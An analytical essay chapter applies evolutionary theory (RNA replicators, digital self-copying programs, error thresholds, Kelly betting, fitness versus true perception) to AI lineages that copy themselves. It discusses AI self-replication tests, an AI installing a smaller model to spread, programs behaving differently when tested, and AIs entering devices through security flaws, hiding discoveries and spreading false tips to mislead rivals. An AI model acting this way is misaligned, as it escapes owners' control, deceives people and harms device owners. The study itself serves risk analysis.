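Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois tested what selection for speed does to a replicator when nothing else matters. *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) describes the experiment. The researchers took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and mixed it with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh mixture. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the time between them in steps to 5 minutes, so that molecules that finished copying early had the best chance of reaching the next tube. The fresh mixtures kept the building blocks plentiful, and the small samples kept the population from outgrowing them.

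After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced infectious RNA. By the last transfer, the molecule had lost 83% of its length and made new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Most of that gain came from being shorter. The enzyme produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as before, and each copy needed only 17% as much RNA.

In a cell, the virus needs genes for its coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube the researchers supplied the enzyme and nothing required a coat, so those genes only slowed copying down. The molecules that won were no longer able to make a virus, but they weren't random scraps either, because random fragments of the RNA can't complete a copy. They had kept what the enzyme needs to recognise and copy them. (Parasites in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, later managed without copying code of their own in much the same way.)

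Scarcity selected for a different trait, the ability to copy quickly with little of a building block. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further extracellular Darwinian experiments with replicating RNA molecules*, cut the supply of one building block to 2% of its normal level for ten transfers and then to 1% for another forty. At the lowest level, the variant that emerged doubled every 1.16 minutes, while a variant selected with a full supply took 1.81 minutes. The new variant was no shorter, and its composition was almost the same, so it had adapted in some subtler way. It was also faster with a full supply, doubling in 0.35 minutes against 0.42, so the trade-off between frugality and speed behind the R* reversal is common but not inevitable.

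The 1967 result suggests a risk in tests where copying is easy. In Anthropic's test on open devices, for instance, a lineage could have spread without any skill at breaking in. Selection for speed would then favour the smallest package that still copies itself, and the lineage could lose abilities it would need once the open devices ran out. The comparison is loose, because RNA can lose a stretch by accident during copying and still work, whereas a weights file with most of its numbers missing is useless. An AI lineage would have to shrink by switching to a smaller model, as GLM-5.2 did when it installed Llama 3.1 8B.

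### Programs that copy themselves and do sums

Spiegelman's molecules only had to multiply. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied programs whose chances to multiply depended partly on solving a problem.

The team, most of them at Google, filled a simulated world with 524,288 random programs. Each was 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old microprocessor. The researchers divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a formula to calculate, such as 2n or n³. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. Each program then ran alone on three test inputs. If it got all three right, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 0.3 to as much as 1, with a smaller increase the more steps it took.

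In an interaction, the simulator placed two programs end to end in memory and ran the code from the start of the first. When the run ended, the contents of the two halves of memory replaced the original programs. The simulator never copied anything, so a program could spread only if its own code wrote a copy over its partner. Getting the sums right therefore didn't help a program that couldn't copy itself, and eventually a program that could would overwrite it. The simulator usually paired neighbours, but one time in twenty it picked a partner from the whole population.

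Self-copying programs emerged reliably from the random code. The first kind to spread used a long chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. This left no room for arithmetic, so the population solved fewer problems as it spread. Then a compact copier took over. It used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and it could work with as few as four bytes. This left room for arithmetic, so the population solved more problems than before.

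The problems sped up this takeover but were not its only cause. In control runs with no problems to solve, the compact copier still replaced the long one, but later. It had an advantage because random changes were less likely to break it. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction, a different compact copier, built around a loop, took over in the runs with problems. In runs without problems, it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

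In another control, the simulator did the copying, and programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. These programs solved quadratic formulas (those with n²) in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. They solved cubic formulas in 21 to 31% of runs, compared with 4 to 7% when programs had to copy themselves.

Competition within a single niche was not enough to produce good problem-solvers. Isolated niches solved nothing harder than linear formulas. Even when the researchers devoted the whole population to one formula at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest formulas. When niches had occasional contact, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for solving harder ones.

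In a minority of runs, the deduction for long calculations led to the evolution of programs that behaved differently in tests than in interactions. One memory register was always zero during interactions but almost never zero in tests, when it held the test input. Some programs used this difference to stop early in tests. Others used it to skip their copying code, which would have added steps to the test without producing a lasting copy.

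The study supports only a limited claim for premise 3, that useful work can spread along with self-copying. It spread here because the researchers had made it a way to get more interactions. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that their problems were simple and all of one type. The 32-byte limit also makes the conflict between copying and useful work much sharper than it would be in a large model, where instructions for copying would take up a negligible share of memory. In AI the conflict would be over computing time, since a chip installing successors isn't doing paid work.

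## Accuracy in copying

A fast copier gains little if its copies don't work. Accuracy was the third quality Dawkins looked for in his molecules, and in 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a replicator must copy itself.

### The error threshold

Suppose the best variant in a population is a string of L symbols, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u. A copy is perfect only if all L symbols are right, which has probability (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose also that this variant makes s copies in the time a rival makes one. (This s has nothing to do with the shares in the Price equation.) For every copy a rival makes, the best variant makes s(1 − u)^L perfect ones, and it keeps its place in the population only if that number is above 1. Taking logarithms gives

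L < ln(s) / u

With s = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. A string of 5,000 symbols would be copied perfectly less than 1% of the time, so it would be lost even if it copied ten times as fast as its rivals.

Extra speed raises the limit slowly because the limit is proportional to the logarithm of s. A variant that copies a hundred times as fast as its rivals can have up to 4,600 symbols, but halving the error rate instead would give the same limit. With a more ordinary speed advantage of 10%, the limit is 95 symbols.

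Copying errors were a serious problem for early life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives error rates of 0.1% to 1% per symbol for molecules that copy without proofreading, which limits them to between 100 and 1,000 symbols. Enzymes that correct errors would raise the limit, though they would use energy. But a molecule short enough to survive without such enzymes is too short to encode them, a puzzle that *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls Eigen's error threshold paradox.

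The formula makes the crude assumption that one string is best and all the others are equally inferior. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) report in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* that mathematicians have proved the formula for that case, and they warn against using it for any other. Some patterns of fitness have no sharp threshold.

A population can also cross the threshold without going extinct. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann show this with two types in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005). In one example, the better type makes three copies and the other makes two, but errors spoil the better type's copies twice as often. When errors spoil half of the better type's copies and a quarter of the other's, each type leaves 1.5 good copies. If errors become any more common, the better type disappears, but the other keeps growing until errors spoil half of its copies.

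### Why digital copying escapes the limit

A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. If every bit mattered, a variant with a 20% advantage could tolerate no more than one wrong bit in 44 trillion. If the hardware got one bit in 10 trillion wrong, more than half of all copies would contain an error, and competitors would displace the variant.

Copying software avoids this by checking the copy. It can split the file into a million blocks and calculate a checksum for each, a short number that depends on every bit in the block. If the checksum of a received block doesn't match, the software sends that block again. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that an accidentally damaged block passes the check is about 1 in 10^77. In this example, fewer than one block in a million has to be sent again on average, so near-perfect fidelity takes almost no extra time.

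Researchers who want copying errors in software have to add them deliberately. Avida, a simulated world in which self-copying programs compete for processor time, has a copy command designed to fail at a rate the experimenter chooses, as *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony* explains.

AIs therefore differ little in how accurately they copy themselves. Perfect copying also produces no new variants. Without another source of them, the fittest existing variant would take over, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

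### Where new variants come from

New variants of AI systems come from changes that people or programs make on purpose. They can fine-tune a model, edit an agent's files, or merge two models, often by averaging their weights, so the result has two parents. They can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, and AI systems may increasingly design their own successors. Harris contrasts this with biology, where mutations are small, random and approximately reversible.

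The accuracy of a compressed or retrained copy depends on what is compared. It matches the original poorly bit by bit, but its answers may be almost the same. Selection depends on the traits that affect how many copies a system leaves, so a compressed model that keeps those traits is an accurate copy for that purpose. A copy can also keep one trait and lose another. For example, it might write code as well as its parent but no longer refuse dangerous requests.

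A less faithful copy may be fitter. A model stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 takes up a quarter of the space, so it can be sent over the same network in a quarter of the time and fits on cheaper hardware. If it loses only a little skill, it could easily spread further than the original.

Losses can build up, though. Suppose each generation trains a new model to imitate the last one and keeps 99% of some skill. After fifty generations, only about 60% of the skill is left. If each new model is instead trained to imitate the original, the loss stays at 1%. Biological lineages normally can't do this because they have no stored copy of the original to go back to.

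The error threshold also applies to whole traits. In the earlier example, fast systems had a 20% advantage over slow ones. If more than one in six of their copies came out slow, the fast systems would eventually disappear, because losing one in six already cancels the advantage (1.2 × 5/6 = 1). Frequent retraining could eliminate a useful trait in this way, and checksums would not prevent it, because the software would copy each slow version perfectly.

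### When perfect copying loses

Perfect copies of a successful system are likely to succeed only while conditions stay the same. For example, suppose two kinds of program each spread through a different security flaw. Only one flaw is open at a time, and every ten rounds an update closes it and opens the other. Each round, two copies replace each program whose flaw is open, while programs whose flaw is closed leave no copies.

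Suppose one lineage of programs copies itself perfectly, while in a second lineage one copy in ten is a variant. If both start with a single program of the original kind, after ten rounds the first has 1,024 programs, while the second has only 357 of the original kind and 40 variants. If an update then eliminates the original kind but not the variants, the first lineage dies out and the second continues from its 40 variants.

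More generally, if conditions switch every n rounds and a lineage alters a fraction m of its copies, the number of programs suited to the new conditions grows over each cycle by a factor of

2^n · (1 − m)^(n − 1) · m

Growth per cycle is largest when m = 1/n. With a switch every ten rounds, a lineage that alters 10% of its copies grows about fortyfold per cycle, while one that alters 1% grows ninefold and one that alters half stays the same size. The best rate is lower when conditions change less often. If each flaw stayed open for a thousand rounds, it would be one copy in a thousand.

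Selection doesn't reliably find the error rate that is best for long-term adaptation. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes experiments in Avida that started with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions each. Populations with a fixed, high error rate adapted considerably faster in the long run than populations whose rate could evolve. Harmful errors immediately reduce the number of descendants a lineage leaves, whereas the rare useful ones bring benefits later, so selection can favour more faithful copying even when it slows adaptation.

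Viruses face the same conflict. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) cites experiments in which poliovirus evolved more accurate copying when researchers treated it with ribavirin, a drug that causes copying errors. It also cites evidence that more accurate copying limits the ability of RNA viruses to evolve.

Software can escape much of this trade-off. In a virus, one error rate determines both how well the good version survives and how many new versions appear. An AI lineage can keep exact copies and make altered ones separately, and it can restore an old version from storage if old conditions return. It still has to use resources on altered copies, most of which may be useless. A company that saves these resources by running a million identical copies of one model will do well until someone finds a weakness they all share.

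### Survival of the flattest

Fast variants can also lose when copying errors are frequent, even if conditions never change. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar variants lie close together. A variant on a tall, narrow peak copies very fast, but a small change to it is disastrous. A variant on a lower, flatter hill copies more slowly, but its altered copies work nearly as well as the original. When errors are common enough, the variant on the flatter hill wins, a result known as survival of the flattest.

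In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) compare variants by the product σQ, where σ is how fast a variant copies itself and Q is the share of its copies that work. The variant with the higher product wins. In their example, one in ten altered copies of variant A still works, compared with one in five for variant B. If the two copy at the same speed and half of all copies are altered, 55% of A's copies work and 60% of B's do, so B grows about 9% faster. If nearly all copies are altered, B grows about twice as fast.

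If A is 50% faster than B, B can win only if more than 91% of copies are altered. The error rate has to be this high because most altered copies of B fail too.

The number of traits that change at once matters a great deal. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population around a smooth peak of height f_max:

λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here d is the number of traits, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical size of a random change to the width of the peak. If a narrow peak has ν = 1, one ten times as wide has ν = 0.01. With two traits, the population on the narrow peak grows at 38% of its maximum rate and the one on the wide peak at 90%. With ten traits, the figures are 0.8% and 61%, so the narrow peak would have to be about 75 times as high as the wide one for its population to grow faster.

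In 2001 Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested the idea in Avida. They took 40 ancestral programs and evolved two populations from each, one with four times the error rate of the other. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) gives the rates as 0.5 and 2 errors per program per copy, and the duration as 1,000 generations. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved with fewer errors copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

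The team then made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete against each other at a range of error rates. In every pair, the faster program won when errors were rare, and the slower one drove it to extinction when errors were common. Wilke said in an account published by Caltech, where he worked, that organisms can "trade replication speed for robustness against mutations and vice versa".

Comas and colleagues repeated the contests with randomly varied starting conditions, whereas Wilke's team had used identical conditions for every contest between the same two programs. The slower program could still win, but on average it needed about 2.0 errors per copy instead of 1.4. One pair of programs showed no clear pattern. Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect would occur in real RNA viruses, which make roughly one error per copy or fewer.

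Sanjuán and colleagues found the effect in a virus two years later, using chemicals that raise the error rate. They let two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, adapt to hamster kidney cells for about 100 generations. To see how sensitive each population was to errors, they measured the growth of 1,000 individual viruses from each. Population A contained the fastest growers but also some that grew very poorly, while most of population B grew at middling rates. The researchers also kept 24 lines of each virus for about 25 generations with as little selection as possible, so that harmful mutations accumulated. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44% in A and by only 6% in B.

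A outgrew B when they competed without mutagens. B did steadily better against A as the dose of the mutagen 5-fluorouracil rose, and won at doses above roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also helped B relative to A.

B won by tolerating mutations, not by having a copying enzyme that kept more of the mutagen out. The researchers sequenced parts of both viruses after treatment and found more mutations in B than in A (about 9.6 per 10,000 symbols against 7.1). The conditions were extreme, however, with the highest dose cutting the maximum number of viruses a thousandfold.

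All of this is consistent with natural selection. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that it is a mistake to treat "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest", because tolerance of errors is part of fitness. The mistake comes from counting all copies, when only the working ones leave descendants.

Flat variants do not always win when errors are common. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* models replicators whose altered copies interact. In this model, populations on steep fitness peaks usually beat those on flat ones, because a lineage can evolve some control over which altered copies it produces and how they interact.

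*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes the experiment closest to AI, in which neural networks evolved with a high mutation rate. Over time, fewer mutations were lethal and more were harmless or only slightly harmful, as the theory predicts.

Exact copies of an AI model get no benefit from this kind of robustness, but models that people often modify might. Suppose users make 1,000 modified versions of a fast model, of which 30% work, and 600 of a slower one, of which 60% work. The slower model ends up with 360 working descendants and the faster one with 300. Similarly, an agent whose instructions work on many models has an advantage over one that stops working whenever a company replaces the model it runs on.

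The analogy is weaker where developers test modified versions before releasing them. They can discard a failed version and try again from the same parent, so a fragile model means extra testing rather than lost descendants. If testing takes few resources, a fast but fragile model can still outcompete a slower, more robust one.

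## Accuracy about the world

People who expect accurate AIs to win are probably thinking more of predictive accuracy than of faithful copying. Predictive accuracy is how well a system's beliefs or outputs match the facts. The best argument that it raises fitness originated in a paper about gambling.

### What a signal is worth

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched, so he can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he can double his capital on every game by betting all of it.

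If the wire is right only 90% of the time, betting everything will sooner or later ruin him. Suppose he bets a fraction b of his capital instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + b and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b. If the wire is right with probability q, his capital doubles in the long run at a rate per game of

G = q · log₂(1 + b) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − b)

The best fraction is b = 2q − 1, or 80% of his capital for a wire that is right 90% of the time. Putting that back into the formula gives

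G = 1 + q · log₂ q + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

For q = 0.9 this is 0.53, so his capital grows by a factor of about 1.44 a game. The same expression gives the number of bits of information the wire carries per game, by the definition the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948.

| How often the signal is right | Bits per round | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
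| 75% | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, took up the same question for living things, such as a dormant seed that receives the first spring rain. An earlier paper of the same title, by Bergstrom and Lachmann, describes the simplest case. Each year is one of two kinds, and each organism develops a form that suits one kind and leaves no offspring in the other. If all members of a lineage develop the same form, the lineage dies out in the first year that doesn't suit it. Without information about the coming year, a lineage grows fastest in the long run by hedging, with the share of members in each form equal to the probability of the kind of year that form suits. A cue that helps predict the year raises long-run growth by exactly the amount of information it carries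 about the environment.

The same arithmetic applies to AIs. Suppose that each week a self-copying program can enter only one of two kinds of device, each equally likely. Each copy must prepare for one kind in advance. Copies that prepared for the right kind leave two successors, and the others leave none. A lineage without information prepares half its copies for each kind and stays the same size. With a signal that is right 90% of the time, it can prepare 90% of its copies for the kind the signal indicates and grow, in the long run, by a factor of 1.44 a week.

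That figure is an upper limit for a signal that all copies share, and it applies in full only when wrong guesses are fatal. The signal adds less to growth when mistakes do less harm. If a wrongly prepared copy still leaves one successor, the signal raises growth by 24% instead of 44%. If the copy leaves 1.8 successors, the signal raises growth by about 4%.

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) shows that a population can exceed the limit when chance affects its members separately. Suppose each copy reads its own signal, also right 90% of the time, and the copies make their mistakes independently. Then every week 90% of them prepare correctly, whichever kind of device opens, and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8. But identical copies of one model are unlikely to get much of this benefit, because they are likely to make the same mistake when they see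 the same data.

In other models, each further bit of information adds less to fitness than the one before. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds this for replicators that switch between two states as their surroundings change.

Kelly's result also requires the gambler to reinvest his winnings. Kelly gives the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. That man should put each dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. An AI whose owner takes all its earnings is in much the same position. Its accuracy makes the owner richer, but leads to more copies of the AI only if the owner decides to pay for them.

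### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Kelly's gambler has inside information, but traders who see the same evidence can still differ in how well they judge it. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) shows that a type grows fastest on average when the probabilities implied by its behaviour match the true ones. Economists had already asked whether a similar rule holds for wealth when traders bet against each other.

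Suppose two AI systems, A and B, trade contracts on whether the price of computing power will rise the next day. It rises on 70% of days. A correctly believes that the probability is 70%, while B believes it is 60%. Each divides its money between the two outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, which is Kelly's best rule whatever the odds. On a day when the price rises, A's wealth relative to B's changes by a factor of 0.7/0.6. On other days it changes by a factor of 0.3/0.4. Over ten typical days, the combined factor is

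(0.7/0.6)⁷ × (0.3/0.4)³ ≈ 1.24

If A and B start with equal wealth, A has nearly nine times as much as B after a hundred days, and B's share keeps shrinking.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if everyone saves at the same rate and nobody invests by Kelly's rule, the most accurate trader doesn't necessarily end up richest. One reason is that a trader who misjudges the odds and also invests badly for those odds may happen to hold the best portfolio, because the two mistakes cancel. Sandroni (2000) built on this finding in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* He let traders choose how much to save, and showed that among equally patient traders the accurate ones prosper and drive out the rest.

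*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this. Its main result is that in complete markets, where traders can insure against or bet on every possible outcome, only beliefs and patience decide who survives in the long run. Among traders who learn by updating probabilities as evidence comes in, the market favours those with fewer unknowns to estimate, as long as the truth is among the possibilities they consider. A system that starts with the right assumptions therefore has an advantage over one that has to learn them.

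Patience can matter more than accuracy. Suppose A spends 5% of its wealth each day on things other than investment, and B spends 2%. Over ten days this multiplies A's relative wealth by (0.95/0.98)¹⁰, or about 0.73. A's better beliefs multiply it by 1.24, so the combined factor is 0.91 and A falls behind. In the long run B owns nearly everything, although its beliefs are worse. For an AI lineage, patience would mean putting income into more copies or more capital, and a lineage that does so could outgrow a better-informed one that doesn't.

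The result fails in incomplete markets, where the traders' attitudes to risk can matter too. If the only investment available is a share in one data centre, a trader who overestimates its future profits may save more than an accurate trader and end up richer, because no contract lets the accurate trader bet against the mistake. Real markets are incomplete in many ways. For example, an AI that correctly predicts which security flaws will stay open can't buy a contract on most of them.

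Blume and Easley later showed that even in complete markets, the conditions on accuracy and patience in these earlier papers are necessary for survival but not sufficient. The theorems also assume that someone enforces contracts, since a correct forecast earns nothing if the losers can refuse to pay.

Even if rich AI systems are accurate, accuracy may not have made them rich. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, argues that traders with more money have stronger reasons to acquire information, so they tend to forecast better. A lineage that became large by luck could likewise afford better data than its rivals.

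Selection for accurate individuals can also make the population as a whole less accurate. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that a market that keeps only its most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. If the true value is 50 and two forecasters say 40 and 58, their average is off by 1. If the market eliminates the less accurate forecaster, the error rises to 8.

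### Useful perception and true perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. He and the mathematician Chetan Prakash argue that selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, and that the two usually differ. For example, too little or too much water can kill an animal. An animal with only a few possible perceptions may therefore do best if it perceives both a puddle and a flood as "bad" and a moderate amount of water as "good".

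*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two strategies for choosing between options. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each option and picks the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages each option's payoff over all possible states, weighted by their probability, and picks the option with the highest average.

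For example, an AI agent might have to choose between two jobs with vague descriptions. The first is most likely an ordinary task worth $30 (40%), but it could be a hoax (30%) or already taken (30%), and pay nothing. The second is most likely a small task worth $10 (40%), but it could be a medium one worth $30 (30%) or a large one worth $50 (30%). An agent using Truth compares the pay for the most likely outcomes, $30 and $10, and takes the first job, which pays $12 on average. An agent using Fitness-only compares average pay and takes the second, which averages $28.

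This is a good argument against relying on one best guess but a weak one against accuracy, because Fitness-only needs the right probability for every possible state, which is more knowledge about the world than Truth uses. With the wrong probabilities, Fitness-only could easily have picked the wrong job.

Hoffman's simulations are a more serious challenge, because in them the winning perception loses information about the world. Martínez reconstructs the model in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. A creature chooses among three items, each with some quantity between 0 and 1, which the creature perceives as one of four ranked signals. In a truthful strategy, a higher signal always means a larger quantity. When more is always better, the best strategy is truthful and earns an average of 0.74. When a middling quantity is best, the best truthful strategy averages 0.48, while a strategy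 that gives the same signal for too little and too much averages 0.67.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected (Leiter Reports, 2019) that the winner in such contests also represents something accurately, namely payoffs, so the simulations show one kind of accurate representation beating another. He has a point, but it doesn't support the expectation that AIs with a true picture of the world will spread. A system that accurately represents only what benefits it could be very ignorant about everything else.

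Martínez's own objection is stronger because it changes the outcome. Some bark beetles judge a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his version, the best dark trees have a weak smell and the best light trees have a strong one. The sense of smell can't detect bark colour, so it can't signal whether a tree is good. The beetle does best if its sense of smell signals how strong the smell is, because it can then combine that with the colour. This truthful strategy scores 0.66, against 0.44 for the best strategy that tries to signal usefulness directly. It does better whenever the best smell strengths for dark and light trees are reasonably far apart.

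*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of tasks instead. Its simulated creatures saw eleven quantities of a resource, each as either red or green. In every generation, 1,000 creatures made 100 choices each, then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Each task assigned different payoffs to the eleven quantities. A creature always knew its task and could adjust its choices to suit, but it couldn't change which quantities looked red. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks, and counted how often the most common kind of perception kept the quantities in order.

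With one task, order-preserving perception did best in 8% of simulations, mostly because the useful division happened to match the true one. It did best in 12% of simulations with five tasks, a majority with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

A true perception is moderately useful in every task, while one that suits a single task is a handicap in most others. But the winners' picture of the world was crude. Most of them had split the eleven quantities near the middle, so red and green meant little more than "small" and "large". Many tasks were also needed for true perception to have this advantage, although human life and general-purpose AI might easily involve that many.

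Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add that in a changing environment, information that seems useless can raise fitness, up to a point. A creature that has recorded only what matters today may lack the information it needs when something else starts to matter.

A general-purpose AI model that users give thousands of kinds of task resembles the creatures with 2,000 tasks, so selection should favour one that represents the world fairly accurately. A program with one narrow job is closer to Hoffman's original model. So is a model that its owners can cheaply retrain for each job, because its perception doesn't have to stay fixed while its tasks change. Each retrained version could keep whatever distortions suit its job. If users reward answers that please them, selection favours models that give pleasing answers, whether or not those answers are right.

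### The price of accuracy

All these models treat information as free or nearly free. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, note that free information never lowers an organism's reproductive value. When acquiring information uses resources, staying ignorant can be the better strategy.

*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* calculates how much reproduction a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, can give up to gather information and still outcompete a rival. In the model, one kind of phage collects information from its environment and adapts its behaviour, while its rival follows the best fixed strategy. When a phage kills its host, it releases a burst of new phages. If both kinds release 15, the informed phage eliminates its rival. But gathering information takes resources, which could make its bursts smaller. If they fall to between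 12 and 13, the informed phage eventually disappears. In that environment, information is therefore worth giving up at most about a sixth of each burst.

Eliassen (2009) describes two species of parasitic wasp that lay their eggs in other insects and behave as though they had made a similar calculation. Both ignore their recent finds when hosts are evenly spread, because finding one host then gives no clue about the next. The generalist of the two does adjust its search when it hunts a species that lives in clusters.

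For an AI, the main drawback of accuracy is often the time it takes. While a system checks its work, gathers more data or reasons for longer, a faster rival may already have acted. Suppose a quick check takes one hour and is right 90% of the time, while a thorough one takes two hours and is right 99% of the time. If the lineage that prepares for one of two kinds of device can act as soon as it has checked, Kelly's formula gives 0.53 doublings an hour with the quick check and 0.46 with the thorough one, so a lineage that uses the quick check spreads faster despite being less accurate.

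If every round also includes ten hours of installation, the quick check gives 0.048 doublings an hour and the thorough one 0.077, because the extra hour is now a small part of the round. An extra hour spent choosing the right device would hardly matter on household devices, where installation took more than a day in Anthropic's tests, but it could matter a great deal if the AI had to use a flaw before the device's manufacturer repaired it.

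Whether the more accurate system earns more also depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose one system completes ten jobs an hour and gets 90% right, another completes six and gets 99% right, and each correct job pays $1. If mistakes cost nothing, the fast system earns $9 an hour and the careful one $5.94. The careful one earns more only if each mistake costs over $3.26. A customer who can quickly spot a bad answer and ask again will probably prefer the fast system, but one who uses the output to run a power station should prefer the careful one.

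A system with a fixed amount of computing power often has to trade speed for accuracy, or accuracy for speed, whereas Premise 3 treats them as qualities that help a variant together. Better technology can ease this tradeoff, so a newer model may be both faster and more accurate than an older one. Among variants built with the same technology, the winner is likely to be the one whose balance of speed and accuracy suits its environment, and the best balance differs between environments.

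### Information as a resource

Any number of copies can use the same fact at once, but not the same chip. A fact's advantage can still shrink as more rivals learn it, so AIs may compete to be the only ones who know it.

Kelly's private wire is valuable only because it delivers results before they become common knowledge. He notes that when bettors find a bet that pays too well, their extra betting lowers the odds until the bet is fair. In a shared pool, this can happen quickly. Suppose the public bets $50 on each of two teams, and those who backed the winner divide the whole pool in proportion to their stakes. One person who knows the result and bets $10 on the winner makes $8.33 in profit. If ten people know it and each bets $10, each makes $3.33. If a hundred do, each makes 48 cents. The information is equally accurate in all three cases, but together the informed bettors can never win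 more than the $50 the public put on the losing team.

If AI copies all find the same bargain, customer or security flaw, each would make it less valuable to the others. The first to act gets most of the benefit, and an accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives after everyone else's, so speed and accuracy help each other here. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, show that how traders gather information affects their chances of survival differently depending on the kind of information.

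An AI that finds an open device could protect its advantage by keeping the discovery secret, or by closing the device to others after getting in. Misleading rivals can help even more. Suppose the single informed bettor in the betting pool first spreads a false tip, so that the public puts $80 on the losing team and only $20 on the winner. The same $10 bet now makes a profit of $26.67, more than three times as much as before. Kelly's mathematics gives the general rule that "any deviation from fair odds helps the gambler" who knows the true probabilities. A well-informed system that can recognise others' mistakes can benefit from them, so it has a reason to cause more.

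Competition can therefore favour true beliefs while discouraging correct outputs. In the betting models, systems gain by knowing the facts but not by telling others what they know. An AI that sells answers instead of betting on them may lose customers if they find the answers are wrong. How strongly this favours honest answers depends on how often customers can check them.

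## When people choose which AIs are copied

According to premise 4, people's judgement and human rules of competition make speed and accuracy decisive. Customers exercise some of that judgement when they check an AI's answers. But judgement has this effect only if people control the copying of AIs and reward speed and accuracy when they choose.

Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and its replacement runs on the same technology as Google's Chrome, which had overtaken Internet Explorer. But Internet Explorer had also had an advantage unrelated to merit, because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it from their computers.

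### Who controls the copying

Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which no one does. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, the sceptic who also wrote the Quillette article, goes through their examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Engineers breed AI systems when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them on a benchmark (a standard set of problems) and build the next round from the best. This dates back to the genetic algorithms of the 1960s. Tierra, the world of self-copying programs, was an ecosystem. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody decided which ones should succeed. They evolved parasites and then parasites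 of those parasites, but only inside a sealed simulation.

The two sides disagree about a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. Because the agents also get better at rewriting themselves, Müller and colleagues think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on two sets of programming problems that people chose. He is right that people set the criteria here, although they set the test only once, and a program then picks the agents and produces the new versions.

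In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe people choosing which AIs are copied as domestication. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely meet this criterion because most choose their own mates. Open-weight AI models are in a similar position, because the developer decides what the first version is like, but thousands of strangers then decide which modified versions to copy.

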